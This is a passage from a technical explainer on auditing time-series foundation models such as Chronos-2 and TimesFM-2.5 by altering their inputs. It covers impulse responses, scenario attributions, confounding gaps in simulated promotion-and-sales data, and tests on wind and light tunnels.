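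| Forecaster without memory | −0.5, 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| True effect in the market | −0.5, −0.20, −0.10 | −0.5, −0.70, −0.80 |

The true effect of the pulse fades faster than the effect of the fuel-cost shock in the last section, because the planner returns the price to normal on the second day. After a fuel-cost shock, part of the price increase remains.

Won scores a model's response by its what-if error and its sensitivity. The what-if error, described earlier, is 0 for a perfect response and 1 for no response. The sensitivity is the size of the model's response divided by the size of the true effect, where size is the square root of the sum of squares over the forecast dates. For the three days of the pulse, the forecaster with memory has an error of 0.23 and a sensitivity of 1.11, compared with 0.41 and 0.91 for the forecaster without memory. The forecaster without memory has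 a sensitivity slightly closer to the ideal value of 1, but its error is larger because its whole response falls on the first day.

Moving the pulse to a later date also shows whether it changes the forecast for earlier days. If a price rise on Friday changes the forecast for Wednesday, the forecaster is using Friday's price as information about the whole week. That is legitimate in a conditional forecast, since a high price on Friday may be a sign of a hot week. But the change in Wednesday's forecast makes sense as an effect of the price rise only if customers know about the rise in advance.

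### When one pulse is not enough

Both forecasters above are linear, so a single pulse is enough to work out their response to any price path. Doubling the pulse doubles its effect, and the response to a path is the sum of the responses to its daily pulses. A large neural network may not be linear. Suppose a forecaster does not respond to prices below 1 and lowers its consumption forecast by 0.5 for each unit of price above 1. Raising the price from 0 to 1 has no effect, raising it from 0 to 3 lowers the forecast by 1, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the forecast by 0.5.

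Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen (1993), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Structures*, perturbed the starting point of a nonlinear model and compared the resulting forecasts with baseline forecasts, which is essentially what an auditor does when changing a forecaster's inputs. Potter (1998), in *Nonlinear Impulse Response Functions*, shows that the response to a shock in such a model depends on the shock's size and sign, the history before it, and the shocks that come later. Potter argues for averaging over those later shocks, because setting them all to zero can let small errors in the estimated model cause large changes in the result.

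*Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (Pfarrhofer and Stelzer, 2025) uses a machine-learning model of the US economy in which each equation is a sum of 250 small decision trees. The paper simulates the model forward from every date in the record, with and without a shock, and averages the differences. An auditor can do the same with a foundation model by drawing many histories from the company's records. The auditor should report the spread of the responses as well as the average, because a forecaster that lowers its consumption forecast after a price rise in summer and raises it after one in winter could have an average response near zero.

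Changing an input directly is simpler than shocking a nonlinear model in one respect. Gouriéroux and Lee (2025) explain in *Identification of Impulse Response Functions for Nonlinear Dynamic Models* that the data may allow many different definitions of the shocks. An auditor who changes a price path enters the numbers directly and doesn't have to define a shock.

### Tracing a surprise and dividing up a scenario

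A generalized impulse response traces a surprise in one series without assigning a cause to it. Koop, Pesaran and Potter (1996) introduced it in *Impulse response analysis in nonlinear multivariate models*, and Pesaran and Shin (1998) developed it for VARs in *Generalised Impulse Response Analysis in Linear Multivariate Models*. In the notation of the last section, the response after $k$ periods to a one-unit surprise in series $j$ is

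$$\Phi_k\,\frac{\Sigma_j}{\Sigma_{jj}}.$$

Here $\Sigma_j$ is column $j$ of the matrix of error variances and covariances, and $\Sigma_{jj}$ is the variance of the error in series $j$. The fraction is the best guess of every series' forecast error, given that series $j$ came in one unit above its forecast. Multiplying the fraction by the matrix $\Phi_k$ gives the expected effect on every series $k$ periods later.

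In the electricity market, the errors in price and consumption are uncorrelated, so a surprise in the price doesn't change the forecast of consumption for the same day. The generalized response of consumption over three days is 0, −0.2 and −0.2, compared with −0.5, −0.45 and −0.325 after the fuel-cost shock in the last section. Like the conditional forecast, the generalized response mixes hot days with days of expensive fuel, so it is a fair benchmark for a forecasting program but a poor measure of the effect of a price decision.

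Generalized impulse response analysis is attractive mainly because its results do not depend on the order of the series, unlike results based on the timing assumptions described earlier. *Generalized Impulse Response Analysis*, a critical note, argues that the method still makes extreme assumptions, which contradict one another unless the errors are uncorrelated. Calculating the response to each series in effect puts that series first in the timing order, and two series cannot both come first. In the electricity market, the errors are uncorrelated, so the contradiction disappears, but the response still does not measure the effect of price.

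Scenarios usually assume a whole path, often for several series. Caspi and Ginker (2026), in *What Drives the Scenario?*, calculate how much each assumed value contributes to a VAR's forecast. They treat the assumed values as if they were data and use a standard algorithm, the Kalman smoother, to write the forecast as a weighted sum of all values, recorded and assumed. These are the observation weights. Compared with a baseline that has no scenario, the forecast $s$ periods ahead changes by

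$$\sum_j \sum_l w_j(s,l)\,\bigl(\text{assumed}_{j,l} - \text{baseline}_{j,l}\bigr),$$

with one term for each assumed series $j$ and date $l$.

If the scenario fixes only the value on the first future date, the weight equals the generalized impulse response. With a longer path the two differ, because each assumed value affects how surprising the others are. An assumed value can also change the forecast for earlier dates. Suppose a series starts at its usual level of 0, half of each day's deviation carries over to the next day, and every day's shock has the same variance. If a scenario sets the second day's value to 1 and leaves the first day open, the best guess for the first day rises from 0 to 0.4, since a high second day often follows a high first day.

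Caspi and Ginker try the method on a five-series model of the US economy, estimated on quarterly data from 1986 to 2015. In their 20-quarter scenario, the credit spread (the extra interest companies pay compared with the US government) widens by about two percentage points, and the oil price rises to about 60 percent above its baseline before falling back. Forecast inflation, excluding food and energy, drops at first, almost entirely because of the credit spread. The contributions from oil are about a tenth as large. Of the 40 assumed values, the ten most important are all early values of the credit spread. Keeping only those ten and returning the other 30 to baseline reproduces about 94 percent of the variation in the revision to the inflation forecast.

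A central bank can use the weights a forecaster gives its inputs to see which assumptions deserve attention, without making any structural assumptions. But the weights would be the same whether wider spreads cause low inflation or merely accompany weak demand, so the bank can't use them to distinguish the two.

The exact weights depend on the VAR being linear, so they don't carry over to a foundation model. An auditor could change one assumed value at a time and record each response, but the responses may not add up to the total change in the forecast. If a forecast drops by 1 only when the price is high on both Monday and Tuesday, raising the price on either day alone has no effect, so the recorded responses add up to 0 instead of a drop of 1. The check with ten values still works, because it only requires resetting inputs and running the model again.

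### Forecasters against simulated machines

Won applied the two-run procedure to three foundation models, using simulated machines and processes for which the true effect is known exactly. Each system has an input, such as a force, and an output, such as a position. The forecaster receives 1,024 past values of both and forecasts the output 128 steps ahead under the original input and under six alternatives, including half the input, double the input and no input. For comparison, Won fitted classical engineering models to the same history without using any knowledge of the system's physics. The table gives median what-if errors over 30 instances of each system.

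| Simulated system | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after fine-tuning | Best classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow response with a delay | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Simple oscillator | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Oscillator with two frequencies | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Oscillator with a stiffening spring | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Resonance followed by saturation | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Oscillator with friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

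The other two foundation models, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS (a model for tabular data, adapted to time series), hardly respond because of how they take in covariates by default. Their errors are within 0.02 of 1 on every system, and their sensitivities are below 0.15. TimesFM-2.5 uses a linear regression that relates the output to the input at the same moment. In a machine with inertia, a push has most of its effect later, so the regression finds almost no relationship. When Won added 32 delayed copies of the input as covariates, the sensitivity of TimesFM-2.5 rose to between 0.81 and 1.08. Its errors were still between 0.40 and 0.87, so the response was about the right size but the wrong shape.

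TabPFN-TS can use covariates much better than Chronos-2 when their effect is immediate. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) calculated each hour of a target series from that hour's traffic, electricity and solar data, then gave the models those data as covariates. When the models forecast one day ahead from a week of history, the covariates cut the normalized squared error of TabPFN-TS from 0.361 to 0.001 but slightly raised that of Chronos-2, from 0.186 to 0.200. In a similar test, Chronos-2 did better relative to TabPFN-TS when the target depended more on its own past.

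A forecast can also depend on which input slot holds the information. According to *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026), Chronos-2 forecasts a series almost perfectly when a future covariate contains the answer, but fails to use the same information when it comes from a covariate that runs ahead of the target and has only past values. An auditor who enters a planned price change in the wrong slot could mistakenly conclude that the model doesn't respond to price.

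In Won's experiments, Chronos-2 responds to earlier inputs in the right direction, but its response is only 0.33 to 0.80 of the true size. On the simple oscillator, a longer history reduces the error until it levels off at 0.57 with 8,192 past values, whereas a classical linear model reaches 0.02 with 256. The auditor cannot correct the response by scaling it up, because the response to a pulse also has the wrong shape, and even the best single multiplier would leave an error of 0.56.

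Won drove the simulated systems with random inputs, so no confounder linked input and output. The weak response is therefore a different fault from the slope of 0 that confounding produced in the electricity market, and a forecaster could have both. The random inputs also explain why models with more accurate forecasts mostly had more accurate responses, unlike in the electricity market.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further, fixes much of the problem. Won fine-tuned Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on one computer, using 3,000 simulated series from every system in the table except the one with friction. Its sensitivity rose to between 0.83 and 0.96. It then did better than the best classical model on the saturating system and slightly better on the excluded friction system. A specialised model trained on the same series came close to these results, so most of the improvement comes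 from the training data.

The repair makes some forecasts less accurate. On 200 ordinary hourly series without covariates, the fine-tuned model forecast less accurately than the original in 82 percent of cases. On measurements from a real system called Silverbox, fine-tuning raised the forecast error from 0.54 to 0.63, while a classical linear model had an error of 0.08. This is partly because Silverbox oscillates faster than the simulated training systems. Bai, who tried a similar repair, thinks the main risk is a model that has begun to respond to interventions, but by the wrong amount, because people may trust it more than the original.

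Real records do not contain the true effect of changing an input, so Won uses a weaker check. Won replaces the future input with the input from another period and tests whether the forecast gets worse. The forecasts from TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS barely changed. This check can detect a forecaster that does not respond to the input, but a forecaster that responds by the wrong amount can still pass.

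Ashok and colleagues tested the newer TimesFM-3 on simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. When a future event repeated input values from the history, TimesFM-3's error was about 75 percent lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. The error of the best foundation model, TS-ICL, was 80 percent lower. These results are encouraging, but the test depends less on memory than Won's machines do, because the output responds for as long as the input stays changed.

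### Changing the process behind the history

Many forecasters accept no covariates, but an auditor can still examine how they respond to a change in the series itself. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) did this in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*. They wrote a small program that generates a series, then changed one of its settings while keeping the random noise the same. They then compared a property of the forecast, such as its trend, with the same property of the history. They tested Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 on six such programs, with 50 noise sequences for each setting. The models received 200 past steps and forecast the next 200.

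Both models reproduce the wavelength of a noisy wave at every setting. On a random walk with a trend, Chronos-2 largely preserves the trend and TimesFM-2.5 understates it. On two other generators, both models' forecasts are more persistent than the history, meaning that each value resembles the one before it more closely. Jander and colleagues interpret this as a possible bias towards persistence and suggest that the training data, which are weighted towards trends and cycles, might explain it.

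The evidence for that bias is weaker than it looks. A forecast of the typical path should be smoother than any actual path, because it leaves out the noise. One of the generators carries over a fixed share of each value to the next step. If the share is 0.3, less than 1 percent of the last value remains after four steps, so the best forecast is almost flat. Both models' forecasts were nearly flat, so the estimate of persistence depends on tiny movements around a flat line.

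The failures on regime switches are more convincing. In this test, the series rises by about 1 per step for a fixed number of steps, then falls at the same rate for the same number, and keeps alternating with very little noise. A good forecaster could continue the pattern, but TimesFM-2.5 begins to fail when the reversals are 25 steps apart and Chronos-2 when they are 50 apart. The history contains seven reversals at 25 steps, which should be enough to learn from, but only one at 100 steps, which is too few for any forecaster to infer a regular pattern. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of regime length from that of the number of reversals in the history.

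TimesFM-2.5 also loses the pattern of a series that builds up to a threshold of 50 or more and then drops to zero. This result is hard to interpret because a 200-step history would usually contain no drops. At the published step size, a series starting from zero needs about 208 steps to reach 50.

### Which other inputs should move?

Suppose the planner's forecaster also receives the weather $u$ and computes $-0.5X + u$, the best forecast in the first electricity market. She can test how the forecast responds to the price $X$ in two ways, and both results describe the program correctly. If she raises the price by one unit and keeps the weather fixed, the forecast falls by 0.5. In the records, however, when the price is one unit higher, $u$ is half a unit higher on average. If she also raises $u$ by half a unit, the two effects cancel and the forecast stays the same.

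Researchers who study explanations of machine-learning models have argued for years about whether to hold the other inputs fixed when one changes or let correlated inputs move with it. Most of this debate concerns Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the other inputs should stay fixed. When Chen and colleagues ranked a loan model's inputs with the others held fixed and set the top ones to their average values, the predicted risk of default fell much faster than with the alternative ranking. Letting correlated inputs move together can give credit to an input that the model never uses, as happened with body mass index in their mortality model.

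Their other example looks for genes that affect the response to a drug. They simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a model that uses only a few inputs. Letting correlated genes share the credit found more of the 40 than holding the other inputs fixed. But with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes, holding the other inputs fixed did about as well, so the advantage depended on the model. Sharing credit is a sensible way to choose genes to test in the laboratory, though it can't distinguish a gene that affects the response from one that is only correlated with that gene. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the choice between these two methods as often the most consequential one in this kind of analysis and recommends that researchers state which they use.

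Neither rule suits every question the planner might ask. As the earlier example of air-conditioner use showed, some inputs should stay fixed and others should move with the price. So she can run the program without a causal graph, but she needs at least part of one to decide which two runs to compare. If she isn't sure about an input, she can run both versions and see whether the difference matters. Pfarrhofer and Stelzer similarly hold selected series at their baseline path after a shock, which shows how much of the response passes through those series.

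Holding other inputs fixed while changing one can also create combinations that never occur, such as a very high electricity price on a mild day with cheap fuel. Chen and colleagues report the objection that this runs a model on "impossible data points", where its output may be meaningless. In 1993, Gallant, Rossi and Tauchen had already seen a need for realistic perturbations. But a strict rule against unusual combinations would exclude too many tests of policy questions. A price control, for example, produces high prices on mild days because it breaks the usual link between price and weather. The auditor can keep such a test but should report how rarely similar combinations appear in the records. The same caution applies to inputs outside their past range. In *CovNovBench*, Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) found that six foundation models' forecasts nearly always became less accurate on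 such inputs.

### Searching for the smallest change

In research on explaining AI models, "counterfactual" has another meaning. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would give a different prediction, such as the smallest rise in income that would get a refused loan approved. The idea comes from classification, and *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023) extends it to forecasts. An auditor changes the input and measures how the forecast changes, while a user of this method starts with a desired forecast and searches for an input change that produces it.

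Suppose the planner uses the forecaster with memory from the start of this section and wants to lower the third day's forecast by 0.5. Raising the third day's price by 1 is enough and changes only one input. If the "smallest" change is the one with the lowest sum of squared changes, the price must instead rise by 0.24, 0.40 and 0.67 on the three days. The explanation therefore depends on how we measure the size of a change.

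*ConTex* (2026) trains a single function to propose such changes for any input, so users don't need a new search for every forecast. It presents the results as support for decisions about when and how to intervene. To support those decisions, the model response has to match the real effect. With the slope-0 forecaster from the first electricity market, the search would find no price that lowers forecast consumption, although a higher price would lower actual consumption. A search that can change any input may also propose cooler weather or lower consumption last week, but the planner can't change either.

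## Does a forecaster report an effect or an association?

Company records rarely come from random inputs like those of Won's simulated machines. An ice cream seller's promotions, for example, may follow the weather, which also affects sales. Bai built an audit around such confounding and ran it on four forecasters. Bai preregistered the audit, fixing the test conditions and the criteria for each verdict before running any foundation model.

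### One common cause, two kinds of history

Bai simulates three series. In the ice cream example, $Z$ could be the temperature, $X$ the spending on promotions and $Y$ the sales, all measured as deviations from their usual levels:

$$Z_t = 0.6Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^Z_t$$

$$X_t = 0.5X_{t-1} + \alpha Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^X_t$$

$$Y_t = 0.5Y_{t-1} + \beta X_t + \gamma Z_{t-1} + \varepsilon^Y_t$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random influences with variance 1. The number $\beta$ is the effect of promotion on same-day sales and equals 1 in the main test. The number $\alpha$ is the seller's reaction to the previous day's heat, and $\gamma$ is the direct effect of that heat on sales. If $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both above zero, $Z$ is a confounder.

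The forecaster receives 512 past values and forecasts the next 64. Some histories are confounded ($\alpha > 0$), and others are randomized ($\alpha = 0$), as if the seller had chosen promotions by lottery. For each history, Bai runs the forecaster on two promotion plans, one of which is one standard deviation higher on every future date. The response is the change in the first day's forecast, divided by the change in promotion.

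The forecaster also receives different amounts of information about $Z$: none, its past values only, or its past and future values. In the last case, the future temperatures are the same in both runs because promotions don't change the weather.

### Why the best forecast gives the association

When training penalizes squared errors, the ideal forecaster returns the average outcome among cases that match its inputs, $E[Y \mid \text{history}, X = x]$. In a confounded history, cases with more promotion also have hotter weather, so the model response includes the effects of both the promotion and the extra heat.

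The heat part disappears if the forecaster has temperature data and compares only cases with the same temperature. Bai's proof of this holds for any causal system and any neural-network design, but it requires the variables the forecaster takes into account to block every path that links $X$ and $Y$ through a common cause. None of these variables can be an effect of $X$, as air-conditioner use was an effect of price in the planner's market.

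*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every opened box in the expert's records contains a prize. A model fitted to these records without the expert's knowledge predicts a prize with certainty whichever box is opened. If someone without that knowledge picks a box, the true chance of a prize is one half. Ortega and colleagues study models that treat their own actions as evidence about the world, which they regard as a separate problem from confounded records. The arithmetic is the same, though, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is, while an uninformed person's choice does not.

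### The confounding gap

A forecaster that reports the effect of promotion should answer 1 after both kinds of history, because the way the seller chose past promotions doesn't change what a promotion does. Bai therefore defines the confounding gap as the average response after confounded histories minus the average response after randomized ones. Calculating this gap doesn't require knowing the true effect.

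As a baseline for judging the size of a gap, Bai calculates the gap that an ordinary least-squares regression fitted to the same history should have. We set $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$.

**Temperature hidden.** The regression predicts $Y_t$ from $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_t$. The term $\gamma Z_{t-1}$ is missing, so the fitted coefficients also include whatever the two available variables reveal about it. Let $\pi$ be the amount by which the best guess of $Z_{t-1}$ rises when $X_t$ is one unit higher and $Y_{t-1}$ is the same. The coefficient on promotion is then

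$$\beta + \gamma\pi.$$

On a confounded history $\pi$ is 0.51, which gives a response of 1.51. On a randomized history $\pi$ is −0.12, rather than the zero we might expect, because promotions last for several days. A high promotion today therefore suggests a high one yesterday, and if yesterday's sales were no higher than usual despite that promotion, the weather was probably cool. The response on the randomized history is 0.88, so the gap between the two responses is 0.63.

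**Past temperatures only.** The regression now includes $Z_{t-1}$, so its coefficient on promotion is exactly $\beta$. But it has no future temperatures to put into the forecast. Bai's version guesses them from the planned promotions, using the average relationship in the history:

$$g = \frac{\text{Cov}(Z_{t-1}, X_t)}{\text{Var}(X_t)}.$$

The variance of $Z$ is $1/(1 - 0.6^2) = 1.5625$. The covariance $k$ satisfies $k = 0.5 \times 0.6k + 1.5625$, so it is 2.23, and a similar calculation gives a variance of 5.20 for $X$. Hence $g = 2.23/5.20 = 0.43$. Raising planned promotion by one unit also raises the guessed temperature by 0.43, so the response is 1.43. On a randomized history, $g$ is zero and the response is 1.

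**Past and future temperatures.** There is nothing left to guess. The response is $\beta$ after both histories.

| Temperature data | Response after a confounded history | Response after a randomized history | Confounding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.51 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Past only | 1.43 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Past and future | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Repeating this for 16 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ gives 16 predicted gaps, and Bai plots each forecaster's measured gaps against them. The slope is 1 for least squares and 0 for a forecaster free of confounding. A slope of 1.5 means that the forecaster's gap grows 1.5 times as fast as the least-squares gap.

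With the temperature hidden, least squares is close to the best possible benchmark. A forecaster that knew all the equations but not the temperatures, and made full use of the planned promotions, would have a gap of 0.57 in the example, only slightly below the 0.63 for least squares. Least squares is a much more lenient benchmark when past temperatures are provided. In the third equation, the first day's sales depend on the last recorded temperature, which the forecaster has, so a forecaster that used it properly would have no gap on that day. The gap of 0.43 comes from guessing the temperature anyway, a rule that Bai acknowledges is a modelling choice. A foundation model on or above the line in this setting is failing to use information it received.

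### Why a zero gap is not enough

A forecaster that ignores promotions gives a response of zero after both histories, so its gap is also zero. TimesFM-2.5 does this when it runs without its additional covariate layer. A zero gap is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a correct response. Bai reports the gap together with the response after randomized histories, which should be 1.

Bai's attempt at a repair shows why both numbers matter. Bai trained Chronos-2 with an extra input that marked whether somebody had set the promotion or it had arisen by itself. The gap narrowed by 55 percent with past temperatures, but the response after confounded histories barely improved, from 1.72 to 1.57. Much of the narrowing came from the response after randomized histories, which overshot to 1.13.

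An auditor can calculate the gap on a company's own records only if they contain comparable stretches with different amounts of confounding. Bai tried this on records from an electricity transformer, but the estimated confounding hardly varied between stretches, so the near-zero gap for every forecaster was uninformative. Least squares estimated the effect of the chosen input at −0.25 and Chronos-2 at +0.08. Without an experiment, Bai had no way to tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

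### Four forecasters against the line

Bai tested Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 with its covariate layer, TabPFN-TS, and TiRex-2, a foundation model built on a recurrent neural network. TabPFN-TS discards covariates that have only past values, so it has no entry in the second column. The last column compares each forecaster's gap when it has future temperatures with its gap when it has only past ones. For TabPFN-TS, the comparison is with its gap when it has no temperatures.

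| Forecaster | Slope, temperature hidden | Slope, past temperatures only | Share of the gap left with future temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.00 | – | 89% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.26 | 1.62 | 88% |
| TiRex-2 | 1.34 | 1.56 | 107% |
| Chronos-2 | 1.64 | 1.78 | 58% |

All four are on or above the line. With the temperature hidden, the predicted gaps account for 90 to 100 percent of the variation in the measured gaps, but the slopes in the second column are less certain. For Chronos-2, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.36 to 2.29.

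Past temperatures make almost no difference to the size of the gap. The average gap for Chronos-2 is 0.77 without them and 0.73 with them, and for TiRex-2 it is 0.62 either way. A company that adds weather records to its history may get a more accurate forecast, but it is unlikely to get a better estimate of the effect of promotions.

The preregistered plan had no category for slopes this steep. A forecaster could count as associational only if its slope was between 0.6 and 1.4, so the steeper ones are formally "unclassified", and Bai added a label for them afterwards. That is a fair way to handle an unexpected result, but the explanation for the steep slopes also came after the results, so it deserves a little more caution than the slopes themselves.

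The explanation is that half of any deviation in sales carries over to the next day, so a long promotion has a larger total effect than it has on its first day. A regression of sales on promotion that leaves out yesterday's sales mixes the first-day effect with the carry-over. In the example with $\alpha = \beta = \gamma = 1$, it gives a response of 2.32 after a confounded history and 1.33 after a randomized one, a gap of 0.99 instead of 0.63. When Bai replaces the original reference with this cruder regression, the slopes for Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are between 0.94 and 1.17. These forecasters seem to give something like the long-run association from the first day onwards. TimesFM-2.5 does so by design, because its covariate layer is a regression of this kind. Its average response after randomized histories is 1.32, close to the regression's 1.33.

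That design is out of date. Jain and Sen describe how TimesFM-3 takes covariates directly into the main network, but Bai tested only the older version. Ashok and colleagues included TimesFM-3 and the newer TabPFN-3.5 in their benchmark, but they set every covariate directly and left confounded ones to future work. Bai's audit is also a single preprint by one author. The training goal is a reason to expect confounding in newer models too, but the slopes in the table apply only to the versions tested.

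### Effects where there are none

The failure is clearest when $\beta$ is zero, meaning promotions have no effect. Given randomized histories, all four forecasters correctly give an effect of about zero. Given confounded histories, Chronos-2 gives 0.47, TiRex-2 0.48 and TimesFM-2.5 0.72 when they have past temperatures, while least squares gives 0.42. TabPFN-TS gives 0.44 even with future temperatures, which reduce the least-squares estimate to zero. A seller who relied on any of these nonzero estimates would pay for promotions that don't increase ice cream sales.

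A longer history doesn't solve the problem. With 2,048 past values instead of 512, Chronos-2 still has an average gap of 0.98 when the temperature is hidden and 0.85 when it has past temperatures, on the nine combinations with stronger confounding. The problem also occurs when the relationships aren't straight lines. Bai repeated the test on a system in which promotions have diminishing returns, using a flexible regression as the reference. With the temperature hidden, the slopes were 1.35 for Chronos-2 and 1.53 for TiRex-2.

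On DoTime, a separate collection of simulated systems, the same two forecasters predicted the level of the outcome better than every other method except one that had the true answer. But they got the direction of the effect right in only 68 and 67 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for a plain regression that did not adjust for confounding.

### Three ways to fail with the right data

Future temperatures remove the confounding entirely for least squares. The foundation models receive the same numbers and fail in three different ways.

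Chronos-2 partly adjusts. Its gap shrinks to 58 percent of its earlier size, and its response after randomized histories improves from 0.81 to 0.97. On the system with diminishing returns, only 16 percent of the gap remains.

TabPFN-TS and TimesFM-2.5 hardly adjust for confounding. The covariate layer of TimesFM-2.5 leaves out yesterday's sales, so adding temperature removes only same-day confounding. Adding temperature as an input to TabPFN-TS barely changes its response to promotion.

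TiRex-2's gap doesn't shrink, and its response after randomized histories drops from 0.97 to 0.63, and to 0.09 when temperature has its strongest effect on sales. The drop occurs even where there is no confounding to remove. The forecaster relies so heavily on temperature that it gives promotions too little weight. Bai calls this covariate dominance, and a company could cause it by adding a useful, accurate weather forecast to its inputs.

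### Cannot know and does not use

It would be unfair to blame a forecaster for a wrong effect that no method could have found. Bai separates the two situations with matched pairs, which are systems that produce the same data on $X$ and $Y$ but have different effects. These systems have no memory:

$$Z = \varepsilon^Z, \qquad X = Z + \varepsilon^X, \qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + s\,\varepsilon^Y$$

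Here $s$ is the size of the remaining noise in $Y$. From the equations we get

$$\text{Var}(X) = 2, \qquad \text{Cov}(X,Y) = 2\beta + \gamma, \qquad \text{Var}(Y) = 2\beta^2 + 2\beta\gamma + \gamma^2 + s^2.$$

A smaller effect of $X$ can be offset by a larger effect of $Z$, and $s$ can then absorb what is left:

| System | Effect of $X$ ($\beta$) | Effect of $Z$ ($\gamma$) | Noise ($s$) | Var($X$) | Cov($X,Y$) | Var($Y$) |
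|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 2 | 3 | 11.25 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.18 | 2 | 3 | 11.25 |
| B2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.90 | 2 | 3 | 11.25 |
| B3 | 0 | 3 | 1.50 | 2 | 3 | 11.25 |

All the random influences are normally distributed, so systems with identical variances and covariances produce identically distributed data. In every row, a regression of $Y$ on $X$ has a slope of $3/2 = 1.5$, which is not the effect of $X$ on $Y$ in any of the four systems.

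Bai pairs system A with each of the others and measures how much of the true difference in effects a forecaster recovers. If it reports an effect of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B3, it has recovered half. When $Z$ is hidden, a forecaster has the same data for both systems, so it should give the same answer for both. Least squares then recovers −1 percent, which is zero apart from noise. Chronos-2 recovers between 2 and 17 percent and TiRex-2 recovers 5 or 6 percent, whether $Z$ is hidden or the models have its past values.

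The setting with past values of $Z$ is less obvious because the covariance of $Z$ with $Y$ differs between the systems. It equals $\beta + \gamma$, which is 2 in system A and 3 in system B3. An analyst who knows that $Z$ causes $X$ could use this covariance to recover every effect in the table. But the data on all three variables would look the same if $X$ caused $Z$. Setting $X$ one unit higher would then raise $Z$ by half a unit, so the total effect on $Y$ would be $\beta + 0.5\gamma$, which is 1.5 in all four systems. Whether 1.5 is the right answer therefore depends on whether $Z$ causes $X$ or $X$ causes $Z$, which the data don't show.

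When the auditor supplies the future of $Z$ and keeps it the same in both runs, the question itself says that $Z$ stays fixed. What remains is the effect $\beta$, which a regression of $Y$ on $X$ and $Z$ estimates correctly. Least squares recovers 100 percent of the difference, Chronos-2 75 percent and TiRex-2 34 percent. Here the forecasters have the information they need and leave part of it unused. (By another test, in which Bai searched the models' internal states, the true effect leaves a readable trace there even when the forecast is wrong.)

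If the effect is not identified, a better forecaster won't help. The company needs a defensible assumption or new data, such as records of the confounder or results from an experiment. If the available information is enough to identify the effect but the forecaster doesn't use it, the company could retrain the forecaster or use a regression instead.

### A wind tunnel and a light tunnel

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two small machines that are a compromise between a simulator and a real market. One is a wind tunnel with two fans and several pressure sensors. The other is a tunnel where a coloured light shines through polarizing filters onto light sensors. A computer sets the fans and lights and records the sensor readings. The physics is understood well enough to give a reliable causal graph.

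In the wind tunnel, Bai treats the power of the intake fan as $X$, the power of the exhaust fan as $Z$ and the air pressure as $Y$. The computer moves each fan's power at random, so the full record can be used like an experiment to measure the effect of the intake fan, which is 16.4 units of pressure per unit of power. But within a short stretch, two series that wander at random often drift together by chance. A forecaster that sees only such a stretch has much the same difficulty as it would with a confounder, and the difficulty varies among the 722 stretches.

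The results differ considerably from those in the simulations. Chronos-2 responds with 33 to 47 percent of the true effect and TiRex-2 with 18 to 22 percent, depending on what information they receive about the exhaust fan. When the fans swap roles, Chronos-2 responds with 65 to 77 percent and TiRex-2 with 39 to 44 percent. In the light tunnel, Chronos-2 reaches 56 to 84 percent. In the wind tunnel, the responses hardly vary with the amount of chance confounding, and they stay weak even when the forecasters receive the exhaust fan's future settings. Bai interprets this as insensitivity to the input, since a forecaster that adjusted properly for confounding would also respond by the right amount.

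A weak, stable response is a poor guide to the size of an effect, but a regression on a short, confounded stretch of data can be worse. With only past data on the exhaust fan, least squares has a typical error of 34.8, more than twice the size of the effect, because the chance correlations distort its estimate. Chronos-2 has a typical error of 11.3. When the exhaust fan's future settings are included, least squares has the lower error, 7.9 compared with 10.5.

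Gamella and colleagues warn that success on their machines may not carry over to more complex systems. Failure on them is more informative, because a forecaster that misjudges a box with two fans will probably also misjudge a company's market, which is harder to understand.

### Too strong and too weak at once

Won finds that Chronos-2 responds too weakly to changes in its inputs, while Bai finds that it responds too strongly. Both can be true because the two papers use different histories. When the histories are randomized, which makes them similar to Won's, Bai also finds a weak response, about 0.8 on the first day when the temperature is hidden or only its past is available. When the histories are confounded, promotions coincide with heat, which raises the response by more than the weakness lowers it.

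The two faults can cancel each other out. Suppose the true effect is 1, confounding adds 0.25, and the forecaster reports only 80 percent of the total, so it reports $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$, which is the true effect. If the seller later stops tying promotions to the weather, the forecaster will report 0.8. An auditor who checked only the size of the response on the old records would have passed the forecaster, but one who compared the two kinds of history would have found the gap of 0.2.

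When future temperatures are available, Chronos-2's response after randomized histories rises from 0.77 of the true size with 128 past values to 0.99 with 2,048, but the confounding gap is still 0.39 with 2,048 values.

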